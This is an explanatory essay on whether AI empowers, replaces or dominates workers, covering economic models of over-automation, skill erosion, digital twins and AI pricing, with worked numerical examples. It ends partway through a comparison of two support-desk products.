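# Whether AI Empowers, Replaces or Dominates People: The Role of Incentives

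## What it means for AI to empower, replace or dominate people

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does things that used to take human judgement, such as reading a scan, answering a customer's complaint or deciding which driver gets which parcel. It can empower, replace or dominate people. Empowerment means that people can do, understand or decide more than before, by their own values. Replacement means that the software does people's work and their employer no longer needs them for it. Domination means that somebody else gains power over people that they cannot check, for instance by monitoring their every movement at work or by manipulating them through a product they use. Economists and philosophers disagree about which of these AI will mostly bring, and much of the disagreement concerns incentives, meaning what the companies that build, buy and finance AI stand to gain from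 each.

A program's capabilities do not by themselves determine whether it empowers, replaces or dominates people. In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) economists Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) compare two programs for low-paid workers. Empowerment Companion, developed by a start-up and a social enterprise that employs people with disabilities, talks cleaners through their work orders, including which product removes a grease stain. Amazon Flex is the phone app through which Amazon hires, monitors and dismisses delivery drivers. The economists guess that the technology differs little, and they attribute the difference between the programs to intention. They also admit that they cannot tell whether employers will find it more profitable to use Companion to control workers. Companion already uses computer vision to check that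 the cleaner has finished the job to specification. A cleaner may welcome that check, but a manager could use the same record to dismiss the cleaner.

### The three outcomes

Much of the literature on empowerment concerns poverty and gender. Kabeer's *Resources, Agency, Achievements* (1999) treats empowerment as a process in which people who lacked the ability to make strategic life choices acquire it. That ability consists of resources, the agency to make choices and carry them out, and the achievements that result. A tenant with a chatbot has a new resource, but gains agency only if they understand the lease well enough to decide whether to contest a rent rise, rather than just posting a letter the chatbot wrote. Kabeer's *Gender equality and women's empowerment* (2005) adds that one person's choices should not take the same capacity away from others. This matters at work, where a manager's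 new ability to see everything can leave a subordinate with less choice. The United Nations Development Programme's *Human Development Report 2025* (2025) takes a similar view of AI, holding that the goal of development is for people to live lives they value and have reason to value. On either account, getting more work done per hour empowers people only if it widens what they can choose.

AI can take over some of the tasks that make up a job without replacing the person who does it. Automation means that a machine does a task a person used to do. For example, a waiter takes orders, carries plates and calms customers whose food is late, and a tablet on the table can take the orders. *The Last Ten Per Cent*, from the Economic Innovation Group (EIG), a US policy organisation, warns against treating a job as a checklist and crossing off the tasks that AI can do. Once some tasks are automated,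 others may expand or new ones may appear, which can change the nature of the job. The waiter might lose hours, or might spend the whole shift dealing with angry customers. Augmentation means that AI helps a person do a task better, or do a new one, while the person stays central to it.

Domination has the most exact definition of the three. *Does a Mugger Dominate?* quotes the philosopher Philip Pettit's definition that one party dominates another to the extent that it has the capacity to interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in certain choices that the other is in a position to make. The party does not have to use that capacity. In the standard example, which appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018), a slaveholder who decides to leave the enslaved alone still dominates them. By that reasoning, a depot manager who can cut any driver's hours at will, using an app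 to justify the cuts, dominates the drivers even in a month without cuts.

In the political theorist Frank Lovett's account, domination depends on how hard it is to leave. A driver with no alternative has much more to fear from the app than one who can easily move to an equally good job. Theorists also disagree about what counts as a check on power. In his earlier work, Lovett considers reliably enforced public rules sufficient, whereas Pettit wants the people under the power to have some control over it. A published limit on idle minutes would go some way towards meeting Lovett's standard, but Pettit would ask whether the staff had any say in it.

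Philosophers also disagree about whether a system can dominate people when no identifiable agent is behind it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of warehouses where algorithms set workloads, cut paid hours and even dismiss people, who typically have no way to contest the decision. Pettit and Lovett hold that only agents dominate, though agents may do so through systems. Their view is more useful for a question about incentives, because a company chose the algorithm and could change its settings. Consumers are harder to dominate in this sense, because deleting an app is usually easy. The claim that a product dominates them is plausible where leaving has become hard, or where the product influences their choices in ways they do not notice.

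### Whose incentives matter

Acemoglu and colleagues report that in Colombia, the call-centre contractor Teleperformance began using AI to monitor live video and sound from employees working at home. The system logs people as idle when they don't use their keyboard or mouse for too long, and it sends managers screenshots of people eating at their desks. Teleperformance is the deployer, the organisation that puts AI to use. Developers are the companies that build and sell AI models or products, and funders are the investors, foundations and government agencies that pay for AI to be developed. The state acts as lawmaker, tax collector, buyer and funder. Workers live with the deployer's choice, whereas users of a consumer chatbot at least picked the product. When a developer sells to employers, its customers are the employers rather than the workers being monitored, so it has to please the managers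 who sign the contracts.

Two terms from economics help to explain why these parties want different things. A rent is the part of a worker's pay above what the worker could earn elsewhere. A waiter who makes $25 an hour at one restaurant and could get $20 at any other has a rent of $5 an hour. The owner would like to keep that $5, and one way to do so is to make the waiter easier to replace. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on others and that the decision-maker therefore ignores, such as the smell neighbours put up with when the restaurant keeps its bins in the lane. In *The Turing Trap*, Brynjolfsson (2022) applies the idea to lost jobs, which harm the community as well as the worker, through alcoholism, crime and opioid abuse. The employer who saved the wage does not bear that harm.

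### From Licklider to the Turing Trap

The goals of building machines that match people and machines that help them both date from the early years of computing. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test of whether a machine could imitate a person so well that nobody could tell their answers apart. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider hoped instead for a close partnership in which people set the goals and judged the results while computers did the clerical work. He had tracked his own working hours and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, by finding data, plotting graphs and converting figures. He had already seen the opposite arrangement in large control systems, whose remaining operators were there "more to help than to be helped". He did not expect the partnership to last for ever, conceding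 that machines might one day outdo the brain at most things, perhaps after 10 years or 500.

Brynjolfsson says more of the field's ambition went toward Turing's goal. The AI researcher Nils Nilsson noted that machines with real human-level AI would necessarily be able to do most of the tasks people do for pay. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Brynjolfsson fears this leads to what he calls the Turing Trap, a stable state in which people without power have no way to improve their position. As long as production depends on what workers know, which nobody else can own, workers can insist on pay and a voice in decisions. Once that knowledge is in a machine, somebody can own it. Society could still share the proceeds, but the recipients would depend on whoever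 controls the machines and would have no leverage if the terms changed. In Pettit's terms, replacement would then have produced domination, even if the owners were generous.

### Five kinds of technology

Acemoglu and colleagues call a technology pro-worker if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. They define expertise as the know-how for a particular task, which pays well when it is scarce and someone needs it for something valuable. For example, school crossing guards and air traffic controllers both keep traffic from colliding, but a guard typically earns around $40,000 a year after one to three days of training, while a controller earns about $145,000 after years of training. The economists sort technologies into five kinds by their effect on the value of expertise, and take most of their examples from the electrical trade.

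| Kind of technology | Example | Value of workers' expertise | Labour's share of income | Pro-worker? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labor-augmenting: workers do their existing tasks better | Electric cable stripper replaces a hand tool | Up or down | About the same | Ambiguous |
| Capital-augmenting: existing machines work better | Lighter, faster cable stripper | Up or down | About the same | Ambiguous |
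| Automating: machines take over workers' tasks | Robot that installs cable | Down | Down | No |
| Expertise-leveling: less expert workers do what only experts did | Pulse oximeter, which reads blood oxygen without a blood sample | Up for entrants, possibly down for incumbents | Up or down | Ambiguous |
| New task-creating: work appears that nobody did before | Fibre optics and computer networks, which need skilled installers | Up | Up | Yes |

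A better tool can reduce its user's earnings if it lowers the price of their work. Suppose the electric stripper lets an electrician install 20 per cent more cable an hour, and competition then cuts the price per metre by 30 per cent. An hour's work now brings in 1.2 × 0.7 = 0.84 of what it did before. The category is also narrower than augmentation in the ordinary sense, because it excludes tools that let people do something new. With the robot, electricians gain nothing even if demand for cable soars, because more cable no longer means more work for them. The oximeter lets a medical technician do alone what used to take a phlebotomist, a laboratory technician and a doctor or nurse, which makes their skill at the task less scarce.

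New tasks escape these problems because nobody was doing them before, so the technology undercuts no one. They have also mattered a great deal, since more than six in ten US workers in 2018 were in specialties that did not exist in 1940. Even so, calling new tasks "unambiguously" pro-worker, as Acemoglu and colleagues do, seems too strong given their own evidence. Amazon created more than 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, some with new titles, but most were in warehousing and delivery, where people learn the work quickly and the pay is low. The economists class this as more work rather than new work, so their label fits only new tasks that are hard to learn. The gains may also go to people other than those whose work is automated. After 1980 automation fell hardest on production and clerical workers, while much of the new work was professional, technical or managerial and often required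 far more schooling.

### Three tools for an aircraft mechanic

The economists' most detailed example is aircraft mechanics. The United States had 161,000 of them in 2024, with median pay of $79,000, and has a federal system for certifying them. An airline wants reliable, cheap inspections and repairs, and the economists imagine three tools it could choose to buy.

The first, the Aviation Maintenance Automator, uses cameras and thermal sensors on a hard hat to give the wearer instructions. The wearer needs no certificate, only basic skill with tools and a willingness to follow directions. Pay falls even if the airline hires more people, because it no longer needs workers with a mechanic's skills.

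With the second tool, the AMT Assistant, a trained mechanic uploads readings, photographs and notes from the aircraft bay. The software asks further questions, recommends tests and procedures, fills in the regulatory paperwork and generates practice cases, as a flight simulator does for pilots. The mechanic still makes the diagnosis and can now take on rarer faults. Novices gain most, and veterans no longer have the difficult jobs to themselves. So the Assistant is partly new task-creating and partly expertise-leveling. Only a third tool, AMT Liftoff, which retrains aircraft mechanics to service spacecraft, is purely new task-creating, because by assumption there are almost no spacecraft mechanics to undercut.

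The Automator would also have benefits. It would open the trade to people who now earn less elsewhere, keep pilots and crews flying, and presumably lower fares. The example is fictional, including the field trials in which the Assistant does well. It shows that one business need can lead to tools with opposite effects on the mechanic, but it offers no evidence about which one an airline would choose.

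### Gans's objection

The economist Joshua Gans finds a paradox in the definition of pro-worker technology, which is supposed to expand what workers can do and also make their expertise more valuable. Expertise is valuable partly because it is scarce, so a tool that spreads an ability tends to lower its price. Universal schooling, for example, ended the advantage of the few who could read and write, yet nobody calls it anti-worker. Gans grants that workers' total income could fall when expertise spreads, much as an industry's profits fall when a monopoly ends, but he does not think this condemns schooling or software that spreads expertise in a similar way.

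One way to avoid this contradiction is to define pro-worker AI by its effect on demand. Johnson, in MIT Sloan's *Pro-worker AI, explained*, describes it as AI deployed to increase the demand for human expertise. Demand and supply can rise together, and pay goes up if demand rises faster. But applying this definition requires forecasting demand, which Gans also says is hard to do.

*The Turing Transformation* (Agrawal et al., 2023), an earlier reply to Brynjolfsson that Gans co-wrote, models a product that needs two tasks. Anyone can do one of them, but only skilled workers can do the other well. Without AI, firms hire only skilled workers, who do both. Once AI takes over the skilled task, firms can hire anyone for the other. To illustrate with numbers that fit the model's conditions, suppose one worker in three is skilled and makes 1 unit in two hours, keeping at most all of it, while the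 other two earn 0.6 each outside the industry. Suppose also that the AI costs 0.4 per unit and that splitting the work between worker and machine wastes 30 per cent of output. A worker with AI then makes 2 × 0.7 = 1.4 units in two hours, of which 0.56 pays for the AI and 0.84 is left. The skilled worker's pay falls from 1 to 0.84, the other two workers' pay rises from 0.6 to 0.84, and the total for all three rises from 2.2 to 2.52. If everyone had already been skilled, the same AI would only have lowered pay, which is the Turing Trap. The gains for the other two workers depend on firms competing so hard for staff that workers receive everything left after paying for the AI. If employers could hold pay to 0.6, these newcomers would gain nothing.

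Agrawal et al. have a real case in mind, that of London taxi drivers. Since 1865 these drivers have had to pass a test on the city's streets, the Knowledge, which takes most of them three or four years of study. Phone maps now give anyone the same ability, and ride-hailing apps have turned it into work for millions of people. Acemoglu and colleagues calculate that the earnings of taxi drivers and chauffeurs in the United States fell from 67 per cent of the average in 2000 to 55 per cent in 2018. They decline to call ride-hailing pro-worker, though they grant that the drivers it let in vastly outnumber the ones it hurt. The two groups of researchers largely agree on what happened but disagree on whether a technology that hurts experts can be called pro-worker if a larger number of other workers gain.

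The definition still helps predict whose pay a tool will push down, but it doesn't show whether the tool is good for workers in general, as anyone who approves of mass literacy already accepts. The comparison with schooling is limited because a pupil who learns to read keeps the skill, while the Automator's wearer learns very little and the software's owner keeps the knowledge. Brynjolfsson worried about this shift in bargaining power. Spreading expertise among people and moving it into a machine can have the same effect on a mechanic's wage this year but leave the workforce in very different positions later.

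Gans also wants advocates to identify a market failure before they promote one type of technology over another, as economists did with fossil fuels once they saw that nobody was paying for the pollution. The three economists do allege such failures, but in the abstract of the working-paper version, Acemoglu and colleagues write only that these "may lead to" too little pro-worker AI.

### Good for workers, consumers or the person

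The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank, makes a blunter criticism in *Labor-Displacing Technology Is Good for Labor* (2026). It questions why "pro-worker" should be the decisive test when automation makes goods cheaper and many of the jobs it removes are miserable. Hand packers, cashiers and telemarketers report low job satisfaction. In the latest official count, about 66 per cent of US workers who had lost a job they had held for at least three years were working again, and most of those back in full-time jobs earned at least as much as before. But about a third were not working, and the count covers every cause of job loss, not only technology. ITIF is also unfair to Acemoglu and colleagues, who state plainly that automation is neither immoral nor intrinsically undesirable. But it is right that a measure based on the value of expertise gives no credit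 for relieving people of bad work.

The measure also doesn't count what happens outside work. People with diabetes once needed expertise to test their own blood glucose. A machine now does this expert task cheaply and with little effort from them, which has given them more control over their lives. Driverless taxis may be safer and more convenient for passengers but put ride-hailing drivers out of work. An employer might also raise workers' pay while reducing their autonomy, for example by installing cameras to monitor them.

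In 2024 a Chinese delivery platform added a voice chatbot to its app for couriers with hearing impairments, who could not easily phone customers from the gate of a locked building. They had been completing fewer orders and getting more bad reviews than other couriers with similar experience. The chatbot closed the gap in reviews, and these couriers then outperformed their hearing colleagues. By Kabeer's standard this is empowerment, or close to it, though the couriers still depend on the platform for their orders. Acemoglu and colleagues also count it as pro-worker, although by their categories it looks like expertise-leveling, since it lets one group of workers do what another group already did.

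## Economic models of why employers may replace too many workers

In a competitive market, a profit-maximising employer should choose the technology that raises productivity most. If a mechanic with a diagnostic assistant adds more value than a machine that replaces the mechanic, the airline will make more money by buying the assistant. Acemoglu and colleagues start from this benchmark. They accept that employers may pass over pro-worker tools because the tools work badly or earn less than the alternatives, or because managers expect far more capable AI to surpass these tools within a few years. These explanations alone don't justify government intervention. That requires a market failure of the kind Gans asks for, meaning a reason why the most profitable choice is not the best one for people as a whole.

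Economists have proposed several models of why employers may replace too many workers. Most involve an externality, a harm that the employer doesn't bear. It may fall on the replaced worker, a rival firm or an employee whose skills fade years later. Depending on the model, "too much" automation can mean automation that reduces total output or automation that only reduces firms' combined profits, so the same technology may be excessive by one definition but not the other.

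### Automating jobs because they pay well

Suppose a machine could do the job of the waiter whose $25 an hour includes a $5 rent, and do it just as well for $22 an hour. The owner saves $3 an hour by switching, and the waiter moves to a job that pays $20 an hour and produces $20 of output. The economy gains that $20 but spends $22 on the machine to get the service it already had, so total output after paying for the machine falls by $2 an hour. This equals the waiter's $5 loss minus the owner's $3 gain. Any machine that costs between $20 and $25 an hour saves the owner money but lowers total output. A machine that costs less than $20 raises total output, though the waiter still loses $5.

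In *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025) build an economy-wide model on this idea. Workers earn rents when firms pay extra to keep staff diligent, when employees can bargain, or when union contracts and licensing rules keep pay high. Extra pay for danger or for a rare skill is not a rent. Among the tasks a new machine could do, firms save the most by automating those with the highest rents, so automation tends to remove the best jobs open to people with a given education.

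In the model, the economy becomes less efficient when automation eliminates overpaid jobs. High pay discourages hiring, so firms already employ too few people in these jobs, and one more worker there would add more output than the same worker adds elsewhere. Automation moves even more people out of these jobs and into ones where they add less. Employers with the power to hold pay down also automate too much. They have to raise everyone's pay to attract one more worker, so hiring that worker costs them more than the worker's wage.

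The two economists fitted the model to US data from 1980 to 2016, comparing groups of workers with similar education, age, sex and ethnicity. Within the groups most exposed to it, automation lowered pay most between the 70th and 95th percentiles, which is consistent with the group's better jobs going first. On average, automation moved people out of jobs that paid about 35 per cent more than their alternatives. The loss of this premium, or rent, explains only a fifth of the relative fall in exposed groups' wages, and most of the rest came from weaker demand for their work. The loss of rents had a much larger effect on productivity. Cost savings from automation raised productivity by 3 per cent over the whole period, but the loss of high-rent jobs cancelled 60 to 90 per cent of that gain.

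The accuracy of that last figure depends on how accurately rent is measured. If part of the lost premium compensated people for unpleasant work, the estimate overstates what they lost. Acemoglu and Restrepo adjust for this, but no data set records everything that makes a job unpleasant.

They also assume that pay doesn't adjust. The waiter would rather take $21 than move to a $20 job, and the owner would rather pay $21 than spend $22 on machines. If they could agree on $21, the owner wouldn't buy the machines. Acemoglu and Restrepo acknowledge that their result fails where employers and workers bargain this efficiently. They reply that US workers did move out of high-rent jobs, which suggests that pay didn't adjust enough to keep them there. The assumption fits a national union contract better than a small restaurant where the owner and the waiter can negotiate directly.

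Automation can therefore raise profits even when it lowers productivity. *Study* (Dizikes, 2026), an MIT News article, gives the example of call-centre technology that makes a business less efficient but cuts wages by enough to raise its profits. According to Acemoglu and colleagues, managers in conflict with a union have a further motive to automate, because doing so reduces their dependence on its members. Rents can also encourage surveillance, because an employer who pays above the going rate to motivate people has less need to do so once software can enforce their compliance. The same $5 therefore gives the restaurant owner a reason to monitor the waiter as well as to replace them.

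### Losing customers along with workers

Replaced workers are also customers, and they spend less when they lose their wages. A restaurant that dismisses its waiters keeps all the savings on wages, but other restaurants lose most of the sales those waiters would have provided. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) argue in *The AI Layoff Trap* that competing firms therefore automate more than is good even for their own profits.

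Their model has N identical firms. A person does each task for a wage w, and AI can do it for c, so automating a task saves s = w − c. Displaced workers recover a share η of their lost wages through new jobs or benefits. Workers spend a share λ of their income on what these firms sell. Each automated task therefore costs the firms, taken together, the following amount in sales:

ℓ = λ(1 − η)w

Fitting AI into the work gets harder as a firm goes on. Once it has automated a share a of its tasks, the next one costs an extra ka, where k measures this friction. The firms sell the same product at the same price and share the sales equally, so each loses only ℓ/N of the sales that its own automation destroys. It goes on automating until the next task brings no further gain:

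s − ℓ/N − ka = 0, which gives a = (s − ℓ/N)/k

If the firms decided together, they would count the whole loss:

s − ℓ − ka = 0, which gives a = (s − ℓ)/k

Suppose a day's work on a task costs $100 in wages or $30 with AI, so s is $70. If workers spend half their income in the sector and recover 30 per cent of lost wages, ℓ is 0.5 × 0.7 × $100 = $35. If k is $100, two firms would each automate (70 − 17.5)/100, or 52.5 per cent, of their tasks, although automating 35 per cent would maximise their combined profits. The table extends the calculation to more firms and adds profits and wages.

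| Number of firms | Sales a firm loses by automating one task | Share of tasks automated | Change in profit per original job, against no automation | Workers' income per original job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, or all deciding together | $35.00 | 35% | +$6.13 | $75.50 |
| Two | $17.50 | 52.5% | +$4.59 | $63.25 |
| Ten | $3.50 | 66.5% | +$1.16 | $53.45 |
| Very many | Almost nothing | Nearly 70% | Almost nothing | About $51 |

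With very many firms, competition eliminates the entire profit gain, and workers lose about half their income. Firms that foresee this still automate. When rivals automate, a firm's sales fall, but automating one more task still saves it $70, and it still bears only the same small share of the lost sales. Each firm's best choice is the same whatever the others do, so every member of an agreement to hold back would have a reason to cheat. A monopolist doesn't have this problem because it bears the full loss of sales from its layoffs.

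A tax of ℓ(1 − 1/N) on each automated task charges a firm for the sales its rivals lose. With ten firms, the tax is $31.50. Subtracting this and $3.50 in lost sales from the firm's $70 saving leaves $35, so the firm stops automating at 35 per cent of tasks. A basic income paid to everybody raises sales by the same amount whether or not the firm automates its next task, so it doesn't affect that decision. It may worsen the problem by attracting more firms into the market, each with a smaller share of the sales at stake. Payments that go only to displaced workers help because they raise η. If workers recovered 60 per cent of lost wages rather than 30, ℓ would fall to $20 and the joint optimum would rise to 50 per cent, closer to what firms choose without the tax. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas compare policies only by their effect on this failure, but they still see a basic income as a way to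 protect living standards.

The result depends heavily on friction. If k were $35 instead of $100, automating every task would maximise the firms' combined profits, so firms would no longer automate more than is best for them jointly. Workers would be left with $30 per original job, but no tax could make the firms better off. With no friction, firms harm themselves only if the saving is smaller than the lost sales, which here means AI costs more than $65. At $80, each firm saves $20 a task but loses $35 in sales once everyone has automated. So when AI is easy to install, automation hurts firms as well as workers if AI is only a little cheaper than people, but hurts only workers if it is much cheaper.

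A more basic objection is that money leaving one market usually turns up in another. Owners who save on wages may buy yachts, so yacht builders gain what restaurants lost. If the owners save the money instead, interest rates should fall until somebody else borrows and spends it. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas concede that without frictions, demand would move rather than disappear, and the tax would have no justification. They reply that restaurants can't quickly turn into boatyards, that interest rates can't fall much further when already near zero, and that displaced workers often can't borrow. This case is much narrower than the claim that competition alone makes firms over-automate. They also write that displacement is not yet large enough for the trap to show up, and that the sign of it would be falling profits alongside mass layoffs.

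### When displaced workers cannot borrow

Slower automation can be justified when workers cannot borrow, even if no firm loses a customer. Suppose an investment in automation reduces a worker's income by $100 this year and adds $110 to income next year. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, the investment is worth making. But even if the worker were to receive the whole $110, they might need the $100 now if they are behind on their mortgage. A loan would solve the problem, but banks are reluctant to lend to people who have just lost their jobs.

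*Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2024) models automation when changing occupation takes time. Displaced workers wait for an opening, may be unemployed or retrain for a while, and permanently lose some productivity because not all their skills carry over. Their income is therefore lowest just after their job disappears, when they most need credit. Firms discount future profits at the market interest rate and don't account for workers' need for credit. In the model, a government should therefore slow automation while workers find new jobs, even if it places no value on equality, and stop intervening once they have moved.

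The two economists matched a fuller version to the US economy, including the path of wages in different occupations since 1980. Without intervention, automation takes 16 years to get halfway to its final level. The best policy extends that to 22 years through a tax that starts at about 5 per cent, rises to 7 per cent over a decade and falls to roughly zero by year 25. Workers whose occupations are automated gain the equivalent of 0.80 per cent of their consumption, while other workers lose 0.19 per cent and new generations lose 0.08 per cent. The overall gain is 0.20 per cent.

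These effects are modest. In the ten-firm example from *The AI Layoff Trap*, the tax would more than double the cost of having AI do a task, but the figures were chosen for illustration. Beraja and Zorzi fit their figures to data, and their tax never exceeds about 7 per cent. However, their data come from decades of gradual change, and faster displacement could leave more people short of money at once.

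Their argument for slowing automation also depends on the government being unable, for political or fiscal reasons, to support displaced workers directly. Paying the average displaced worker about $20,000 would help these workers as much as the tax does. The authors doubt that governments would pay this, because the total would far exceed what the United States budgets for Trade Adjustment Assistance, its programme for workers hurt by imports.

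### Managers who let skills fade

An employer can also harm workers by giving them AI rather than replacing them. Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, model an employee whose skill S grows with practice and fades without it. If the employee uses AI for a share u of the work, output is:

(1 − u)S + (α + βS − γu)u

The first part is what the person produces unaided. In the second, α is what the AI adds regardless of who uses it, β is how much more it adds for skilled users, and γ reflects that people hand over the easiest tasks first. Drafting reports from a template has a high α and a low β, since a junior gets nearly as much from the AI as a partner does. Advising a client on strategy has a low α and a high β. In the long run, skill settles at a share 1 − u of the person's potential, so someone who does half their work with AI ends up with half the skill they could have had.

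Even a person who knows that using AI will erode their skill may choose to use it, because the extra output comes now and the loss of skill comes later. Caosun and Aral call this a trap when somebody else decides, but not when the person has weighed both effects and chosen for themselves. In their example, a manager who expects to stay about three years has the employee use AI for 26 per cent of the work, while an employee planning a ten-year career would choose 14 per cent. The employee's skill settles at about 75 per cent of potential under the manager's choice and 86 per cent under the employee's.

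This example is not quite a trap under the paper's definition, which compares a worker's whole career with and without AI. If output at full skill counts as 1 a year and the future is discounted at the employee's rate of 10 per cent, a career without AI is worth 10. With the same equations, the career of an employee who starts at full skill is worth about 10.07 under the manager's choice and about 10.25 under the employee's own. Output eventually settles about 6 per cent below its old level, but the early gains make up for it. However, if skill is worth even about 4 per cent as much outside the job as in it, for instance because it helps the employee find another job, the manager's choice leaves the employee worse off than having no AI.

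Caosun and Aral also credit the employee with all the extra output. If the employer keeps the early gains, the employee gets little in return for the lost skill. On the other hand, in the model people cannot learn from the AI, and the AI's ability stays fixed. If AI becomes better at the work than the employee could ever be, total output rises even when the skill is gone, but the employee still needs a way to earn a living.

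In the model, a workforce can also split into two groups. When AI adds relatively little for experts, juniors rely on it, lose skill and then rely on it more, while seniors keep practising. In one illustration with a potential skill of 5, people who start below about 1.67 lose all their skill, and those who start above it reach their full potential. This threshold is higher when a manager with a shorter time horizon makes the choice for them, so a junior who would have become an expert if left to choose may never become one.

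### Workers who hold back from training their replacement

Employers sometimes need their staff's help to build the AI. In *Incentives for Digital Twins*, Wu and Sundararajan (2025) study a worker who can train an "AI twin", a system that copies how that person works. The manager sees whether the work succeeds but not how much effort the worker put in, so pay has to depend on success.

Suppose careful work costs an analyst the equivalent of $10 in effort and produces a successful report 80 per cent of the time, against 40 per cent for careless work. The smallest bonus that makes care worthwhile is $10/(0.8 − 0.4) = $25 for each success. A careful analyst then collects $20 on average, which is $10 more than the effort costs.

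Now suppose training a twin raises the success rate to 90 per cent with a careful analyst and 45 per cent with the AI alone, and cuts the cost of effort to $6. The bonus falls to $6/0.45 = $13.33, and the analyst's surplus falls from $10 to $6. The reports are better and the work is easier, but the analyst is worse off and so would rather not train the twin.

If the AI's performance on its own improves faster, the analyst's interests can change. Suppose it succeeds 60 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the analyst, whose effort now costs $8. Success is now weaker evidence that the analyst took care, so the manager has to pay a bonus of $8/0.3 = $26.67, and the analyst's surplus rises to $16. But the AI alone is also a decent substitute for the analyst. Keeping the analyst costs $24 on average and raises the chance of success by 30 percentage points, so it is worthwhile only if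 a success is worth at least $80 more than a failure. Otherwise, the analyst loses the job and would have done better to train the AI less.

Unlike the other failures, this one keeps useful AI from being built, because workers who look ahead can't count on sharing the gains. Short-sighted workers train the AI twin as fully as they can and may then lose their jobs to it. Wu and Sundararajan find that the risk is greatest where training brings the largest immediate benefit. They suggest giving workers part-ownership of what they help create, but note that it is hard to work out who contributed what.

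This assumes that workers control how much the AI learns from them. Acemoglu and colleagues report that firms increasingly train AI on their employees' expert performance. If a firm records every call and keystroke, an employee can limit what the AI learns only by doing the job less well.

### If new work appears or prices fall

In most of these models, the argument for slowing automation weakens if displaced workers soon find jobs that pay as well as their old ones. Suppose new tasks raise what the waiter could earn and produce elsewhere from $20 to $23, while the restaurant still pays $25. The economy now gains $23 of output for $22 of machinery, so automating raises total output by $1. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, firms automate too little if displaced workers earn more than before. If workers recover 120 per cent of their old wages, each automated task adds $10 to sales. Very many competing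 firms would still automate about 70 per cent of tasks, but 80 per cent would be best for them jointly, so the right policy would be a subsidy for automation. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas consider such wage gains unlikely in the near future, because past layoffs have caused large and lasting losses of earnings.

Lower prices help less reliably. If a product takes two hours of labour at $20 an hour, and an AI does one of those hours' work for $8, the cost falls from $40 to $28, and competition may bring the price down by 30 per cent. The product now needs half as much labour, so customers would have to buy twice as much to keep the same number of people at work. Few products sell twice as well after a 30 per cent price cut. Customers may spend what they save on other things, which creates work elsewhere. Acemoglu and Restrepo include this effect in their model, but the effect doesn't remove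 the problem of rents. If the restaurant passes its $3 saving on to diners, they gain $3 and the waiter still loses $5.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas leave much of this out. In their basic model, firms produce a fixed quantity, so cheaper goods can't lead to more sales. In a version where AI produces more per task than a person does, firms over-automate even more, because each tries to take customers from the others and none succeeds. Customers would then get more goods for the same money, but Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that their measure, which adds up profits and wages in dollars, doesn't count that benefit.

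*Do we want less automation?* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2023) objects to treating automation and augmentation as opposites. Automating one person's task can augment someone else's labour, as phone maps did for London's newer drivers. Time's *A hidden upside of AI automation* reports that the three economists argue this could reduce income inequality in some cases.

Acemoglu and Restrepo's model offers some support for this view, because it implies that too few people work in jobs with high rents. To the extent that the licensing test, rather than scarce skill, kept London taxi drivers' pay high, a map that lets more people drive for a living moves labour to where it adds more value. A driverless car also takes over navigation, but it removes people from the job altogether. The effect on efficiency therefore depends on whether a tool opens well-paid work to more people or eliminates it.

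The reply from Agrawal and colleagues is less helpful to workers whose skills have lost their value. New drivers' income doesn't help an experienced driver pay a mortgage, and the map's maker has no more reason than before to consider whether the experienced driver can borrow.

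## Economic models of AI sellers: revenue, competition and pricing

Most models of employers take the available AI and its price as given, but both depend on the companies that sell it. A developer builds the products it expects to be most profitable, and their profitability depends on how it charges, what it already sells and how many rivals it has.

### Four ways to charge for AI

Traditional software cost almost nothing to supply to one more customer, so sellers could charge a flat fee per user, or "seat". Each answer from an AI costs the seller money, and some customers use it far more than others. Sellers have therefore added other kinds of charges, which reward them for different things.

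| Charge | Who pays | What the seller gains from a more capable user | What it gains from a more dependent or absent one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscription per user | The user, or an employer for each employee | A renewal, if the product helps; a cancellation, if the user learns to manage without it | Dependent users keep renewing, and those who rarely log in cost the least; an employee who has lost the job to AI brings in nothing |
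| Per unit of use | The user or employer | More sales if skill leads to more ambitious work, fewer if it means fewer attempts | Dependent users send more requests, and software running with nobody present can send more still |
| Per completed job | Usually an employer | Little, unless the fee also covers jobs that people complete with the AI's help | A fee for every job that no longer needs a person |
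| Advertising | The advertiser | Little, and less if the user sees through the ads | More time and trust to sell to advertisers, but somebody has to be there to see the ads |

*From Tokens to Credits to Outcomes* (Gupta, 2026) examined the public pricing pages of the 50 companies on Forbes magazine's list of leading AI firms. Of the 29 product lines with public pricing, 16 were subscriptions with a limit on use. Another 23 had no public pricing, so the overall share could be quite different. Gupta works for the payments company Stripe and left it out of the survey.

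With a flat subscription, the most profitable customer pays every month and hardly uses the product. *The Headless Firm* (2026) notes that heavy users reduce the seller's margin, which gives the seller a reason to limit use or to answer with a cheaper, weaker model. Limits can waste what customers have paid for. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Teaming Up with AI*, report complaints from users who reach their limit before the job is finished. They also suspect that current AI pricing started as an early habit and became the industry norm without being the best arrangement.

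Charging by use has the opposite problem. A seller that charges by the token, a word or part of a word, earns more from a long answer than a short one, and more from five attempts than from one that works. Customers can discourage this by comparing total bills, but only if they can tell which seller's AI would have needed fewer attempts.

### A support desk and two products

Suppose a furniture shop employs 20 people to answer 10,000 customer queries a month, and a developer could build either of two products for it. The first, Coach, finds the customer's order and suggests how to handle difficult complaints. The staff give better answers, and the shop keeps all 20. The second, Resolver, answers 5,000 of the simpler queries by itself, and the shop keeps only 10 people.

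| The developer's monthly revenue | Coach | Resolver |
|---|---|---|
| At $200 for each employee | $4,000 | $2,000 |
| At $1 for each query the AI resolves alone | $0 | $5,000 |

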